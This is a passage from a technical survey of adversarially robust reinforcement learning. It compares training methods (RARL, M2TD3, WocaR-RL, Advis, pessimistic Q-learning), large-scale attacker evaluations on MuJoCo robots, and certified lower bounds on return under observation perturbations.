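Parts wear and traffic builds up, so some parameters do change during an episode, but slowly. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, let the opponent change the physical parameters ψ at every step by at most a distance L:

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L.

With L = 0 the physics never changes, and with a large L the opponent can jump to any setting at each step. The main experiments used three parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and L = 0.001, so moving one parameter across its full range takes 1,000 steps.

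The opponent's next options now depend on ψ, so ψ becomes part of the state. If the agent sees ψ too, a robust Bellman equation again has a unique solution and repeated updates converge to it. This is no longer guaranteed if the agent sees only the ordinary state, which is more realistic.

Zouitine and colleagues added the limit to both RARL and M2TD3 and averaged the results over five robots. On their scale, ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. None of these agents observed ψ.

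| Training | Worst case, slowly changing physics | Worst case, fixed physics | Average, fixed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL with limited changes | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 with limited changes | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

The first column favours the agents trained with limited changes, because they were tested against the same kind of opponent they trained against. Under fixed physics, the two versions of M2TD3 had nearly the same worst-case return, with wide margins of error, but the limited version had a much better average. So training against a weaker opponent did not noticeably lower the worst-case return here, and it made the agents less cautious.

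### Recent comparisons

Newer methods have reportedly outperformed these. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy on trajectories from a generative model steered towards bad outcomes. This method did better than M2TD3 and domain randomisation when the physics changed. Kim and Sreenath give more weight to simulated environments in which the current policy does badly, and their method outperformed the robust methods they compared it with.

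The benchmark by Chen and colleagues, from October 2026, tested many methods under one protocol. Across 220 kinds of disturbance, robust methods scored higher than ordinary ones by 10.3 points on a scale of roughly 0 to 100 when the changes were mild, and by 5.1 points when they were severe. Domain randomisation, a simulator-trained method with no opponent, led under changed dynamics. It ran on soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong algorithm for continuous actions, whereas RARL ran on PPO or TRPO, so the underlying algorithm may explain part of the difference. Even so, the case for a learned opponent over random physics is weaker than it appears in the papers that propose opponents.

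### Choosing the strength of an attack at each state

Every method so far needs someone to set the opponent's limits. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier work assumes these limits are set correctly, although an opponent may pick conditions far harsher than any the agent will meet.

A fixed limit is also a problem because disturbances compound. Suppose an attack makes a robot misstep with some probability at each step, and a misstep is harmless on open ground but fatal on a bridge ten steps long. At 20% per step, the robot crosses only 11% of the time, so it rarely reaches the reward on the far side. At 2%, it crosses 82% of the time but learns little from such a mild attack on open ground.

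Schott and colleagues proposed reward-preserving attacks in 2026 to adjust the strength to the state. Let Q₀(s, a) be the best achievable value without an attack and Q₋(s, a) the best achievable under the worst attack in the set. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve at least:

Q₋(s, a) + α [Q₀(s, a) − Q₋(s, a)].

If crossing the bridge yields a return of 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, an attack with α = 0.6 must still allow the agent to achieve a return of at least 68.

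The choice of α also affects which route is best. Suppose a detour is worth 90 without an attack and 50 under the worst one. If attacks push values down to the limit, the detour is worth 74 at α = 0.6 and beats the bridge. At α = 0.8, the bridge is better, by 84 to 82. In general, the agent switches to the safer route when the worst-case gain exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss without an attack, apart from a correction for attacks that stay above the limit.

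If the set is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, the limit only rescales the normal values. The best normal policy then stays optimal, and the agent learns to recover from disturbances but not to choose safer routes, so the method still needs a sensible set. On the small grid where robust value iteration avoided the goal, a version with α = 0.3 reached it.

For neural networks, an existing gradient attack supplies the direction of each disturbance, and the new method chooses only its strength η. It cannot compute the best policy for every attack, so it uses a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind. Two critics estimate this copy's return:

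- Q_fixed(s, η) assumes strength η at every step.
- Q_adapt(s, η) assumes strength η now and reward-preserving strengths afterwards.

In the experiments, the largest strength in the set was 0.3. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Compute the threshold (1 − α) Q_fixed(s, 0.3) + α Q_fixed(s, 0).
2. Evaluate Q_adapt(s, η) for 40 strengths, starting at 0.3 and multiplying by 0.75 each time. Let η* be the largest that meets the threshold.
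3. Draw the actual strength from an exponential distribution with 99% of its probability below η*, and cap it at 0.5.

The average strength is only about a fifth of η*. The occasional strong attacks give the critics data across the whole range.

The critics learn from stored steps. After a step with reward r and next state s′, Q_fixed(s, η) moves towards r + γQ_fixed(s′, η). Q_adapt(s, η) moves towards r plus γ times the average of Q_adapt(s′, η′), where η′ follows the distribution that step 3 would now use at s′. Each step is weighted by the lagging copy's probability of taking the action divided by the current agent's, because the current agent chose the actions but the critics evaluate the copy. The critics therefore estimate what a recent policy would earn, so the trained attacker no longer guarantees that a fraction α stays achievable.

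Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, starting from a SAC agent, with three training runs per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns under attacks of every strength tested, from 0 to 0.2, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one constant strength did well mainly near that strength. Agents trained at random strengths were more broadly robust, but the agent with α = 0.6 outperformed them under every attack in the main comparison and with no attack. With two other ways of choosing the direction, agents trained for a particular strength sometimes performed slightly better at that strength than the agent with α = 0.6.

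All these attacks falsified the agent's observations. The paper also gives an algorithm for attacks on the dynamics but leaves testing it to future work, so there is no evidence yet, beyond the small grid, that the idea helps when the dynamics change.

### What the training costs

The methods use different tasks and base algorithms, so the numbers of steps show only the rough scale:

| Method | Simulator experience | Main extra work |
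|---|---|---|
| RARL | 500 rounds (100 for the pendulum), with separate batches for each side | Training a second policy |
| Action-robust DDPG | No separate batches for the opponent | As little as one opponent update per ten agent updates |
| M2TD3 | 2, 4 or 5 million steps for 1, 2 or 3 parameters | A critic that covers all settings |
| Limited changes | 5 million steps | An opponent that controls the parameters |
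| Reward-preserving attacks | 20 million steps before the attacks, then 30 million under them | Two more critics, and 40 candidate strengths per step |

In the last method, each critic update uses 1,000 stored steps and averages over the same 40 strengths, which takes about 40,000 network evaluations. M2TD3 needs no experience beyond the agent's own, but it requires a simulator whose physics can be set before each episode.

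Checking the result can take more steps than the training. With three parameters, Tanabe and colleagues ran 30 episodes at each of 1,000 settings. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, so checking one agent could take as many as 30 million steps, six times the number used to train it.

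## Estimating worst-case return without training an attacker

When an attacker falsifies the agent's observations, an algorithm can estimate worst-case return without training an opponent. The attack affects return only by changing the agent's actions, and ordinary training data already shows the effects of those actions, so the algorithm only has to work out which actions an attacker could cause.

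### WocaR-RL: a critic for the worst case

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, built worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL) on this idea. They assume that the deployed agent is deterministic, so each false observation ŝ leads to a single action π(ŝ). Let A(s) be the set of actions π(ŝ) for all ŝ in B(s), and let Q_worst(s, a) be the expected return from taking a and then continuing under the worst attack. It satisfies:

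Q_worst(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) ],

where E averages over the next state s′. This is the earlier Bellman equation for the worst attack, except that the attacker chooses among the actions it can cause instead of among false observations. On Hopper, the search then covers three joint torques instead of 11 observed variables. Repeated updates converge for the same reason as in a robust MDP.

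WocaR-RL trains a second critic to satisfy this equation approximately. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, it does the following:

1. Use convex relaxation to bound the agent's output over all false observations in B(s′). For a robot, this gives a range for each joint torque. With discrete actions, it gives a range for each action's score, and an action stays in the set if the top of its range is above the bottom of every other action's range.
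2. Find the action in the set with the lowest Q_worst. For robots, this takes 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Move Q_worst(s, a) towards r plus γ times that lowest value.

Suppose a car's current reward is −1, and at the next step an attacker can make it drive on, brake or drift into the exit lane. If these actions have worst-attack values of 90, 70 and 20, the target is −1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8.

The policy's training loss then gains two terms. The first favours actions with a high Q_worst. Liang and colleagues explain its purpose with an example of two routes home that earn the same return, one of which passes close to a bomb. A smoothness penalty does not distinguish between the routes, but Q_worst is lower near the bomb, so the agent learns to keep away. The second term is the smoothness penalty from SA-PPO, multiplied at each state by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. In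 Pong, this gap is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle and small when the ball is far away.

In Atari tests with ε = 3/255, WocaR-RL's advantage was clearest under PA-AD, the attack that plans ahead. On BankHeist, it scored 754 under this attack, compared with 508 for RADIAL and 489 for SA-DQN. All three scored about 1,200 with no attack.

### When the estimate is a true lower bound

Convex relaxation usually gives a set of actions that is too large. For a robot, the torque ranges allow combinations that no single false observation would produce. Extra actions can only lower the minimum, so an exact solution of the equation would be a lower bound on return under any attack within the budget. But the bound may be loose. If the extra actions lower the minimum by up to δ at each state, the solution can be too low by γδ/(1 − γ), or 99δ at γ = 0.99.

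A trained Q_worst estimates the worst-case return but doesn't guarantee a bound on it, because a neural network doesn't solve the equation exactly. Training minimises the average squared error, so the critic's estimates may be too high in some states and too low in others. The errors are probably largest for actions the agent rarely takes without an attack, because the recorded experience contains few examples of them. An attacker would often cause these same actions. The gradient search can also miss the lowest value, which makes the target too high.

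Liang and colleagues compared the estimate with the return under PA-AD during training on Walker2d and Ant, and the two followed the same trend. But training rescales the rewards, so the curves have different units and can't show whether the estimate stayed below the true return.

The published code departs further from the theory. Andam and colleagues found that it computes the action bounds for ε = 0.01 in every environment, although the usual test budget on HalfCheetah is 0.15. The set may therefore omit many of the actions an attacker could cause, in which case even an exact solution would not be a lower bound. The code also omits the state weights, which Liang and colleagues report improve robustness.

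Andam and colleagues reimplemented WocaR-RL with action bounds computed for the full budget. Their version earned 5,666 on HalfCheetah without an attack and −89 under the strongest of more than 2,000 learned attackers. They tested each method without SA-PPO's penalty, which may explain part of the drop. However, Liang and colleagues had found that WocaR-RL did well on Hopper even without the penalty.

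### Advis: reweighting ordinary episodes

Adversarial importance sampling (Advis), which Andam and colleagues proposed in September 2026, does not need a second critic. Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. If an attack would make an action half as likely, each recorded use of that action counts half as much.

For a whole episode, Advis multiplies these ratios:

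ρ = product over t of π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π_old is the policy that generated the episode, and π_wc gives the action's probability under attack. The average of ρ times the return estimates the return under attack. An observation attack doesn't change the transition probabilities, so they cancel out of the ratio and the method needs no model of the environment.

Advis chooses π_wc using RADIAL's rule, which gives an action its lowest possible probability if its advantage is positive and its highest otherwise. Suppose a steering command is one standard deviation from the mean, and false observations can move the mean by half a standard deviation either way. If the command has a positive advantage, the rule moves the mean away from it, and the ratio is exp((1² − 1.5²)/2) = 0.54. If the advantage is negative, the rule moves the mean towards the command, and the ratio is 1.45.

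RADIAL applies each ratio to a single step, whereas Advis multiplies the ratios, so an early action also affects the weight of later rewards. Training can maximise the resulting estimate or shrink the gap between it and the ordinary return. Andam and colleagues tried three such losses and found that the best one depended on the robot.

### Long products and short windows

Over 100 steps, the product of the ratios is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9 and about 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1. When episodes are long, a few samples can therefore dominate the average.

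If an attack always shifts a Gaussian policy's mean by half a standard deviation, the average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is e^0.25 for one step, about 12 for ten steps and about 7 × 10¹⁰ for 100 steps. It would take about 70 billion 100-step episodes to reduce the typical error in the estimated average weight to 100%.

Advis limits this problem in several ways. It raises ε gradually from zero, so the ratios start near 1. It can weight each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, since later actions can't affect it. It can also divide by the total weight of the samples at each step, which keeps the estimated reward within the range of the observed ones. The division adds a bias that disappears as the data grow. In Andam and colleagues' tests, the estimates varied least in the version that combined the last two measures.

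Advis also computes the products over short windows of consecutive steps. If each window starts with a weight of 1, the calculation treats the agent as having reached the window's first state without any attack. It also ignores rewards after the window ends, so a false reading that sends a car onto a road with a barrier several windows ahead would seem harmless.

The code can instead carry the weight over from the previous window. This restores the effect of earlier attacks on the estimate, but training still adjusts only the action probabilities inside the current window, so it does not use a crash in this window to correct a wrong turn in an earlier one. Carrying the weights over also brings back the long products.

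### Is the choice of worst action still per-state?

In the earlier two-step example, the agent earns 8.0 without an attack, 2.8 under a per-state attack and 2.0 under a planning attack. Advis would have to produce 2.0 to find the true worst case.

In s1, action a1 is worth 9 without an attack and the state is worth 8, so a1 has an advantage of +1. In s2, a1 is worth 10 and the state 9, so its advantage is again +1. Advis therefore gives a1 its lowest possible probability in both states, 0.6 and 0.2. Reweighting the ordinary episodes then gives:

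| Actions | Probability without attack | Weight | Return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, then a1 | 0.72 | 0.6/0.8 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.167 | 10 | 1.2 |
| a1, then a2 | 0.08 | 0.6/0.8 × 0.8/0.1 = 6 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.20 | 0.4/0.2 = 2 | 4 | 1.6 |

The total is 2.8, the return under the per-state attack. More data would not change it, because it is already an accurate estimate for that attack, which isn't the worst one. Advis chooses the attack one state at a time, using advantages that assume no later attack. Its weights do follow an attack's consequences from step to step, and in that sense it accounts for long-term robustness, as Andam and colleagues say.

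One-step windows, each starting with a weight of 1, would raise the estimate to 3.2 because they don't account for how the attack in s1 makes the agent less likely to reach s2, where it could earn 10.

Computing advantages under attack would fix the example. With s2 worth 2 instead of 9, a1's advantage in s1 becomes negative, so the rule raises a1's probability to 1 and the estimate falls to 2.0. A critic trained under attack could supply such values, but Advis would then need an extra network, which it currently avoids.

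For robots, the rule can also describe an impossible attack. Suppose two steering commands both lie to the right of the mean, and only one has a positive advantage. An attacker would have to move the mean left to make that command less likely and right to make the other more likely, and no single false observation can do both. The estimate may therefore be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case return. Advis still had the best worst-case scores in Andam and colleagues' experiments, so an imperfect estimate may be useful for training.

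### Pessimism about the true state

WocaR-RL and Advis change only the training. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng introduced in 2024, also changes how the agent chooses actions after training. The agent maintains a belief, the set of true states consistent with everything it has observed and done. At each step it does the following:

1. Remove from the belief every state that could not have produced the new observation within the attack budget.
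2. For each action, find its lowest Q-value over the remaining states. Take the action whose lowest value is highest.
3. Replace the remaining states with all the states that this action could lead to.

Suppose a car's position reading may be wrong by up to two metres. If it reads 10, the true position is between 8 and 12. The car drives forward 5 metres, so it is now between 13 and 17. If the next reading is 17, the true position is between 15 and 19 based on that reading alone, and between 15 and 17 when the car combines this range with the previous one.

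This narrowing matters because a larger set makes the agent more cautious. In Sun and Zheng's grid experiment, the worst-case rule scored 176 with a belief and −71 without one, according to *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026).

Training uses the same kind of minimum in the target for Q(s, a):

r + γ · max over a′ of [ min over m of Q(m, a′) ],

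where m ranges over the belief states within the attack budget of the true next state s′. Unlike the WocaR-RL update, this one is not a contraction in general, so repeated updates may have no fixed point to reach.

### Where the robustness comes from

The 2024 method is pessimistic in both training and deployment. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two. They trained one Q-function with the worst-case target and another with the ordinary target, both on experience collected under attack using the worst-case rule to choose actions. They then tested each Q-function with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value at the reported state.

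These are average returns over five training runs on a small map with continuous positions. The attacker tries 32 false observations at each step and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.

| Target in training | Rule at test time | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Worst-case | Ordinary | 4.4 | −15.4 |
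| Ordinary | Worst-case | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 4.6 | −17.0 |

Here the protection comes from the rule used at test time, and the worst-case target adds no measurable protection. A cart-pole test also suggests this. An ordinary network that had never trained under attack kept the maximum score of 500 with the worst-case rule, both under random noise and under a random search for harmful observations. The same network scored 291 and 300, respectively, with the ordinary rule.

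The results on a 5 × 5 grid of cells are less clear. Venkatesh and colleagues took each agent's lowest return over 21 learned attackers and no attack, then averaged over 500 runs. With the ordinary target, switching from the ordinary to the worst-case rule at test time improved this average from −950 to −848. Adding the worst-case target improved it further to −744, but using that target with the ordinary rule did not help, giving −976. Venkatesh and colleagues emphasise how often each change helped. The worst-case rule won in 90% of runs with one Q-function and 76% with the other, while the worst-case target won in 65% of runs when both agents used the worst-case rule.

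None of these agents performs well on this grid. The agent that was pessimistic throughout earned −687 with no attack, while an ordinary agent earned 7. The attacker may report any neighbouring cell, so the pessimistic agent's belief usually contained three or four cells, and the agent avoided possible bombs so cautiously that about 70% of its episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the attack budget is too large for such a small map.

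The worst-case rule also adds computation to every decision. It took 6.8 times as long as the ordinary rule on the grid of cells, 2.3 times as long on the continuous map and 34 times as long on cart-pole. A cart-pole decision took 1.14 milliseconds instead of 0.034, which is still fast enough for many robots.

The cart-pole agent checked only 16 states per decision, combining two values for each of four variables. The same scheme would need 2,048 states for Hopper's 11 variables and 2¹¹¹ for Ant's 111. A coarse search can also miss the worst state between the points it checks. The beliefs in these tests used the true dynamics, which a designer may not know. Sun and Zheng's version instead trains a network to maintain the belief.

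Venkatesh and colleagues suggest saving computation by using the worst-case rule only when the belief is large or the two best actions are close in value. They have not tested this.

### Measured training times

Andam and colleagues timed their implementations on HalfCheetah, training every method for 2 million steps. The times are almost certainly in hours, since the same team needed 1 hour 20 minutes to train one attacker for 2 million steps and test it. The middle columns show the time spent collecting experience and updating the networks.

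| Method | Total | Collecting | Updating | Total relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Advis | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| Advis, batch size near the others' | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| SA-PPO's penalty (SA-Reg) | 2.19 | 0.38 | 1.80 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 2.40 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 | 0.38 | 2.10 | 2.1 |
| ATLA (SA-ATLA) | 2.53 | 0.77 | 1.73 | 2.1 |
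| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 2.83 | 1.73 | 3.9 |

Advis seems to train faster than ordinary PPO, even though it does extra work on each batch. This is because Advis ran five simulators in parallel, while the other robust methods ran two. More simulators produce larger batches, so the same 2 million steps require fewer network updates, and each update handles more data at once. The larger batches also needed higher learning rates.

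The 1.67 figure is therefore the fairer one. By that measure, Advis takes about 40% longer than PPO and about 24% less time than SA-PPO's penalty, the next fastest robust method. The other methods would probably also run faster with five simulators.

Even the comparison with PPO is rough. SA-PPO and PPO collect experience in the same way, but this took 0.38 for SA-PPO and 0.25 for PPO, so the two may have run with different settings.

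ATLA took twice as long to collect experience as SA-PPO because its attacker needs separate episodes. PA-ATLA took more than seven times as long, probably because its attacker also computes a gradient for each false observation. WocaR-RL avoids this extra collection time, but its updates took the longest, and overall it was barely faster than ATLA.

The ranking of methods by training time depends on the task and the code. In Liang and colleagues' Atari experiments, where every method trained on 6 million frames, SA-DQN took about 35 hours, WocaR-RL 18 and RADIAL 17.

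## Testing and certifying worst-case return

Suppose a car's average return is 100 without an attack, and a tester finds an attack that reduces it to 40. The worst-case return is then at most 40, though a stronger attack might reduce the average further. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed attack can push the average below a given value. If that value is 5, the worst-case return is between 5 and 40. Further testing can narrow this range by finding stronger attacks, which lower the upper bound, as can better proofs, which raise the lower bound.

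### More than 2,000 attackers per agent

Andam and colleagues ran an unusually large search for strong attacks in 2026. They trained agents with six robust methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa. Earlier papers had used between 30 and 216 attackers. Each type of attacker covered a grid of settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds per combination.

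Each PA-AD or SA-RL attacker trained for 2 million steps, as long as the agent did, so the full set needed about 4.2 billion simulator steps. Each attack then ran for 1,000 test episodes. Testing all six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, or nearly two months on one processor core for each method. That figure excludes the search for good training settings.

A large search matters because the strongest attacker settings against one agent often fail against another. For each method, Andam and colleagues listed the strongest 5% of the 432 PA-AD settings, about 22 of them, and found that the lists overlapped little. They don't explain why, but a possible reason is that the agent is part of the environment in the attacker's MDP. Each agent therefore poses a different learning problem, and a learning rate that works for one may be useless for another. A tester who tunes attackers on one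 agent and reuses the settings on a second may conclude that the second agent is robust when the attacker is just badly tuned. A small random search would probably miss the strongest setting too, since 30 settings drawn at random from the 432 would include it only 7% of the time.

A smaller search can come close to the strongest attack. Andam and colleagues tried up to 56 random settings of Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA. None beat the best attack from the full grid of 144 settings, but the gap shrank as they tried more settings.

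### Why averages hide collapses

Suppose one agent gets a return of 5,000 against 95 of 100 attackers and zero against the other five, while a second agent gets 4,000 against all of them. The first has the higher mean and median, but anyone who finds one of the five attackers can reduce its return to zero. Andam and colleagues found a real case among five agents that each faced 432 PA-AD attackers. An agent that sometimes collapsed had a higher mean and median return than one that never did.

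They therefore report the lowest score, along with the average over the worst few per cent of attackers (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR). On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-PPO's penalty when that average covers the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and the penalty wins when the average covers more. Only the lowest score bears directly on worst-case return. A tester could raise any of the averages by adding useless attackers, but not the lowest score.

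For each attack, Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the episodes. An attack that makes a robot fall in a fifth of its episodes might hardly lower the score. Even the lowest scores are thus only approximate upper bounds on worst-case expected return.

### The scores

Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under the strongest attack. SA-Reg is SA-PPO's penalty, and SA-ATLA is the original ATLA.

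| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

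On HalfCheetah, SA-Reg and RADIAL work on one state at a time, yet both did far better under attack than SA-ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL, which target return over the whole episode. A better objective evidently doesn't guarantee a more robust agent. Advis did best on all three robots, though on HalfCheetah it beat RADIAL by only 83 points.

Part of this result reverses on Walker2d, where PA-ATLA keeps about four times as much as SA-Reg, possibly because a fall ends the episode on Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah. Keeping every action change small may be enough protection when the robot can recover from a bad step, but when one bad step can end the episode, the agent also needs to avoid positions where a small change would make it fall. However, a fall also ends the episode on Hopper, where SA-Reg came second.

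The table also shows that attackers that plan ahead are not always the strongest. Robust Sarsa, whose critic ignores later attacks, was the strongest attack in 10 of the 18 comparisons. SA-RL was strongest in seven and PA-AD in only one, although PA-AD had the most attackers. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA kept a return of 3,736 under PA-AD and 4,701 under SA-RL, but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. A tester who used only planning attackers would have overestimated its worst-case return by more than 2,000 points. PA-AD may have been weaker partly because the new code uses a different loss from the original to find the false observation.

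### How far to trust the ranking

Andam and colleagues proposed Advis, and they wrote their own versions of all its competitors. They also removed the smoothness penalty that published versions of ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL normally add. This isolates what each method contributes, but it means that the table doesn't rank the best published agents. In the 2021 tests, for instance, ATLA with memory and a penalty kept 4,806 on HalfCheetah, against 343 for the bare version here. (The attackers and the simulator version also differed.)

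Training was also shorter than in the original ATLA experiments, which used 5 million steps on these robots. Each method had three training seeds, and the results under attack vary widely. On Walker2d, the standard deviation is 1,463 for Advis's lowest score and 2,097 for SA-Reg's. Andam and colleagues also chose each method's final settings using the same attackers that produced the final scores, which probably inflates every method's scores somewhat.

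SA-PPO also beat bare ATLA in the 2021 tests, which were run by a team with no stake in Advis. WocaR-RL's collapse on HalfCheetah has no such independent support. Advis's lead varied with the budget and the base algorithm. Under Robust Sarsa on Hopper, it beat SA-Reg by 640 points at a budget of 0.05 but by only 37 at 0.1. When the base algorithm was A3C instead of PPO, its lead on Hopper was 4 points.

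### How random noise yields a guarantee

The certificates described so far cover single actions, so one gap can leave them with almost nothing to say about return. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by bounding the total reward directly. (They are a different team from the Kumar and colleagues of earlier sections.)

Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every observation before choosing an action. Suppose a car's true position is 10 metres and σ is 2 metres. If an attacker shifts the reading by 1 metre, the policy receives noisy readings centred on 11 metres instead of 10. The two distributions overlap so much that any outcome likely under one must be fairly likely under the other, whatever the policy does with the readings.

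If an outcome has probability p without an attack, its probability under attack is at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and B is the attacker's budget. Unlike the per-step budget ε, B covers the whole episode. The attacker may divide it freely, as long as the squares of all the changes add up to no more than B².

Suppose the car reaches its destination with probability 0.9, which earns 100, and otherwise earns nothing. The guarantee shrinks quickly as the budget grows:

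| B/σ | Guaranteed chance of arriving | Guaranteed expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 78 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 4 |

When many different returns are possible, the same formula bounds the chance of exceeding each level, and together these chances bound the average.

For a single observation, the formula follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart. An episode is harder to analyse because the attacker can watch the effects of earlier noise and adapt, so the combined changes no longer amount to a simple shift. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting doesn't weaken the guarantee, which is the same as if the attacker used the whole budget on one component of the first observation.

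They also built a task and a policy for which the bound is exact, so improving on it requires some knowledge of the task or policy. In tests on Pong and CartPole, their agents' guaranteed average return was higher than the average return undefended agents earned under a practical attack. The noise adds almost no computation to each decision, though it can lower the return when there is no attack.

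### Why the guarantees cover only small attacks

The attacks in the robot experiments are far too large for these certificates to cover. On Hopper, Andam and colleagues let the attacker change each of the observation's 11 components by up to 0.075 at every step. The largest such change is 0.075 × √11 ≈ 0.25 per step by the measure that defines B. Over 1,000 steps, the total grows by a factor of √1,000, to about 7.9. Keeping B/σ at 1 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of 7.9 on observations scaled to vary by about 1, which is too much noise for any robot to balance.

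*CROP* (2021) has the same square-root growth in its bounds on the mean and percentiles of return. It also bounds the return of each episode by working out which actions an attacker could cause at every step and searching the action sequences that could result. This search can be enormous, since two possible actions at each of 100 steps allow 2¹⁰⁰ sequences.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate bounds for each level of return with one optimisation. It finds the lowest average return among all distributions over episodes within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. One suitable divergence is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. If it is at most d, the worst an attacker can do is move probability d from the highest returns to the lowest.

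For an attack whose absolute changes add up to at most ε over the episode, d is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. When ε/σ = 0.5, d is about 0.20, so the car's guaranteed return falls from 90 to 70. The same approach covers attacks that replace some of the agent's actions.

Mu and colleagues report tighter bounds than earlier methods when the budget limits the sum of squares. Kumar and colleagues' bound can't be improved if one knows the full distribution of returns, so the tighter bounds presumably come from better use of a limited sample.

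### Guarantees for a risk-averse user

A guaranteed average still allows some disastrous episodes. In September 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extended Mu and colleagues' method to a measure that counts bad episodes more heavily. For a return X and a negative number β, this exponential utility is:

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

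For small β, the utility is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variation more. With β = −0.6, a return that is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a utility of 0.87, slightly below its mean of 0.9. Under an attack with ε/σ = 0.5, the total-variation bound guarantees a utility of at least about 0.64.

The certificate needs no attacker. It takes these steps:

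1. Run the noisy policy for a modest number of episodes and record the returns.
2. Use them to solve a convex problem with only two unknowns.
3. Run a larger number of fresh episodes and evaluate the bound with those two values fixed.
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the bound holds with 99% confidence.

The fixed values give a valid bound even if they are not the best ones, so a poor solution in step 2 only makes the certificate looser. The margin in step 4 is about 5% of the range of the sampled quantity with 1,000 episodes, and 1.6% with 10,000. (As printed, the sampling routine takes an exponential after every reward instead of once per episode, which is presumably a misprint.)

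Li, Panda and Xiang's proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. They justify this by noting that an early change affects everything after it, but that doesn't rule out a later change doing more harm. A lemma by Kumar and colleagues seems to supply the missing justification for the two kinds of budget in the experiments, because it limits how much an attack spread over the episode can change the probability of any event. The assumption still needs justification for budgets based on higher powers of the changes.

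The experiments used Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine that wears out. In all three, risk-averse training usually gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even when the certificate was for average return. But too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again. On Lunar Lander, they rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

The machine problem suggests why. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine when it is less worn, so a slightly false reading is less likely to change its decision. A policy that is too cautious pays for repairs the machine doesn't need.

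The gains were largest for big budgets, where the certificates are weak. On Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and the budgets ran up to 1. By the formula, d is already 0.95 at a total absolute change of 0.2, so the bound is calculated as if an attacker could turn nearly every episode into the worst one. The comparison then mostly shows which policy has the least bad worst episode, and risk-averse training would be expected to do better on this with or without an attacker.

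### An error bound is not a certificate

Some theorems about attacks guarantee less than they appear to. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, train drones to keep a safe distance when GPS positions may be false. Instead of searching for the worst false observation, they use a formula:

ŝ = s − κ · sign(∇V(s)),

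where κ is the largest allowed error in each component. They prove that the resulting estimate of the lowest V(ŝ) is off by at most (L/2)‖κ‖², where L limits how fast the gradient of V can change. For networks whose output has sharp corners, as theirs does, no finite L works at a corner, and they give a looser bound.

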